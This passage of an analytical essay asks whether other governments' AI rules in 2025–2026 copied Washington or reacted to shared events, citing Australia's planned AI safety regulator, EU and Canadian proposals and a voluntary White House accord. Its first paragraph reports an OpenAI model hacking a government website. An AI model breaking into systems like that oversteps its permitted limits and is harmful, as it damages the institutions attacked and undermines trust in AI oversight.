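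Australia's announcement fits the shared-event explanation better than the idea that it copied Washington. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) links the announcement to the OpenAI model that hacked a government website. Information Age reports that Albanese said of the breach, "it can't be allowed to happen again". The US federal government had no mandatory rules for Australia to copy, and *United States* (Tam) reports that bipartisan bills in Congress for audits, incident reporting and powers to shut systems down have not become law.

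Australia may have copied American states instead, since its plan resembles parts of the California and Illinois laws, but the plan also resembles the EU's code of practice. A shared definition or threshold would be evidence of borrowing, and the Australian plan has neither yet. If the bill defines a frontier company by revenue above $500 million, the case that Australia copied California will be much stronger.

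If the tightening of 2026 was a shared reaction to hacking incidents, the loosening of 2025 may likewise have been a shared reaction to industry complaints and fear of falling behind in AI. Anyone who discounts the tightening because of a shared cause should consider discounting the loosening for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on what the correlation is used for. A forecaster who only wants to predict other governments' rules can rely on any stable pattern, whatever its cause. But someone who wants to know what would happen abroad if Washington changed its policy needs to know whether American policy influences the other governments. If a shared cause explains the correlation instead, a change in American policy alone would not change their rules.

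By autumn 2026 the EU was also seeking rules that Washington opposed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that Virkkunen promised to keep pursuing a global agreement on AI security, although Trump had called existential risk from AI a "hoax". The EU also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada, which has no binding AI law, proposed an international Technology Stability Board. None of these proposals binds companies, so they don't count as divergence.

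Washington responded to the incidents mainly with the voluntary White House accord. California's attorney general investigated and subpoenaed OpenAI, and Australia promised a statute with penalties. All three reacted within a few months, but they differed widely in how far they went, and the tight-correlation claim requires a similar degree of change as well as similar timing.
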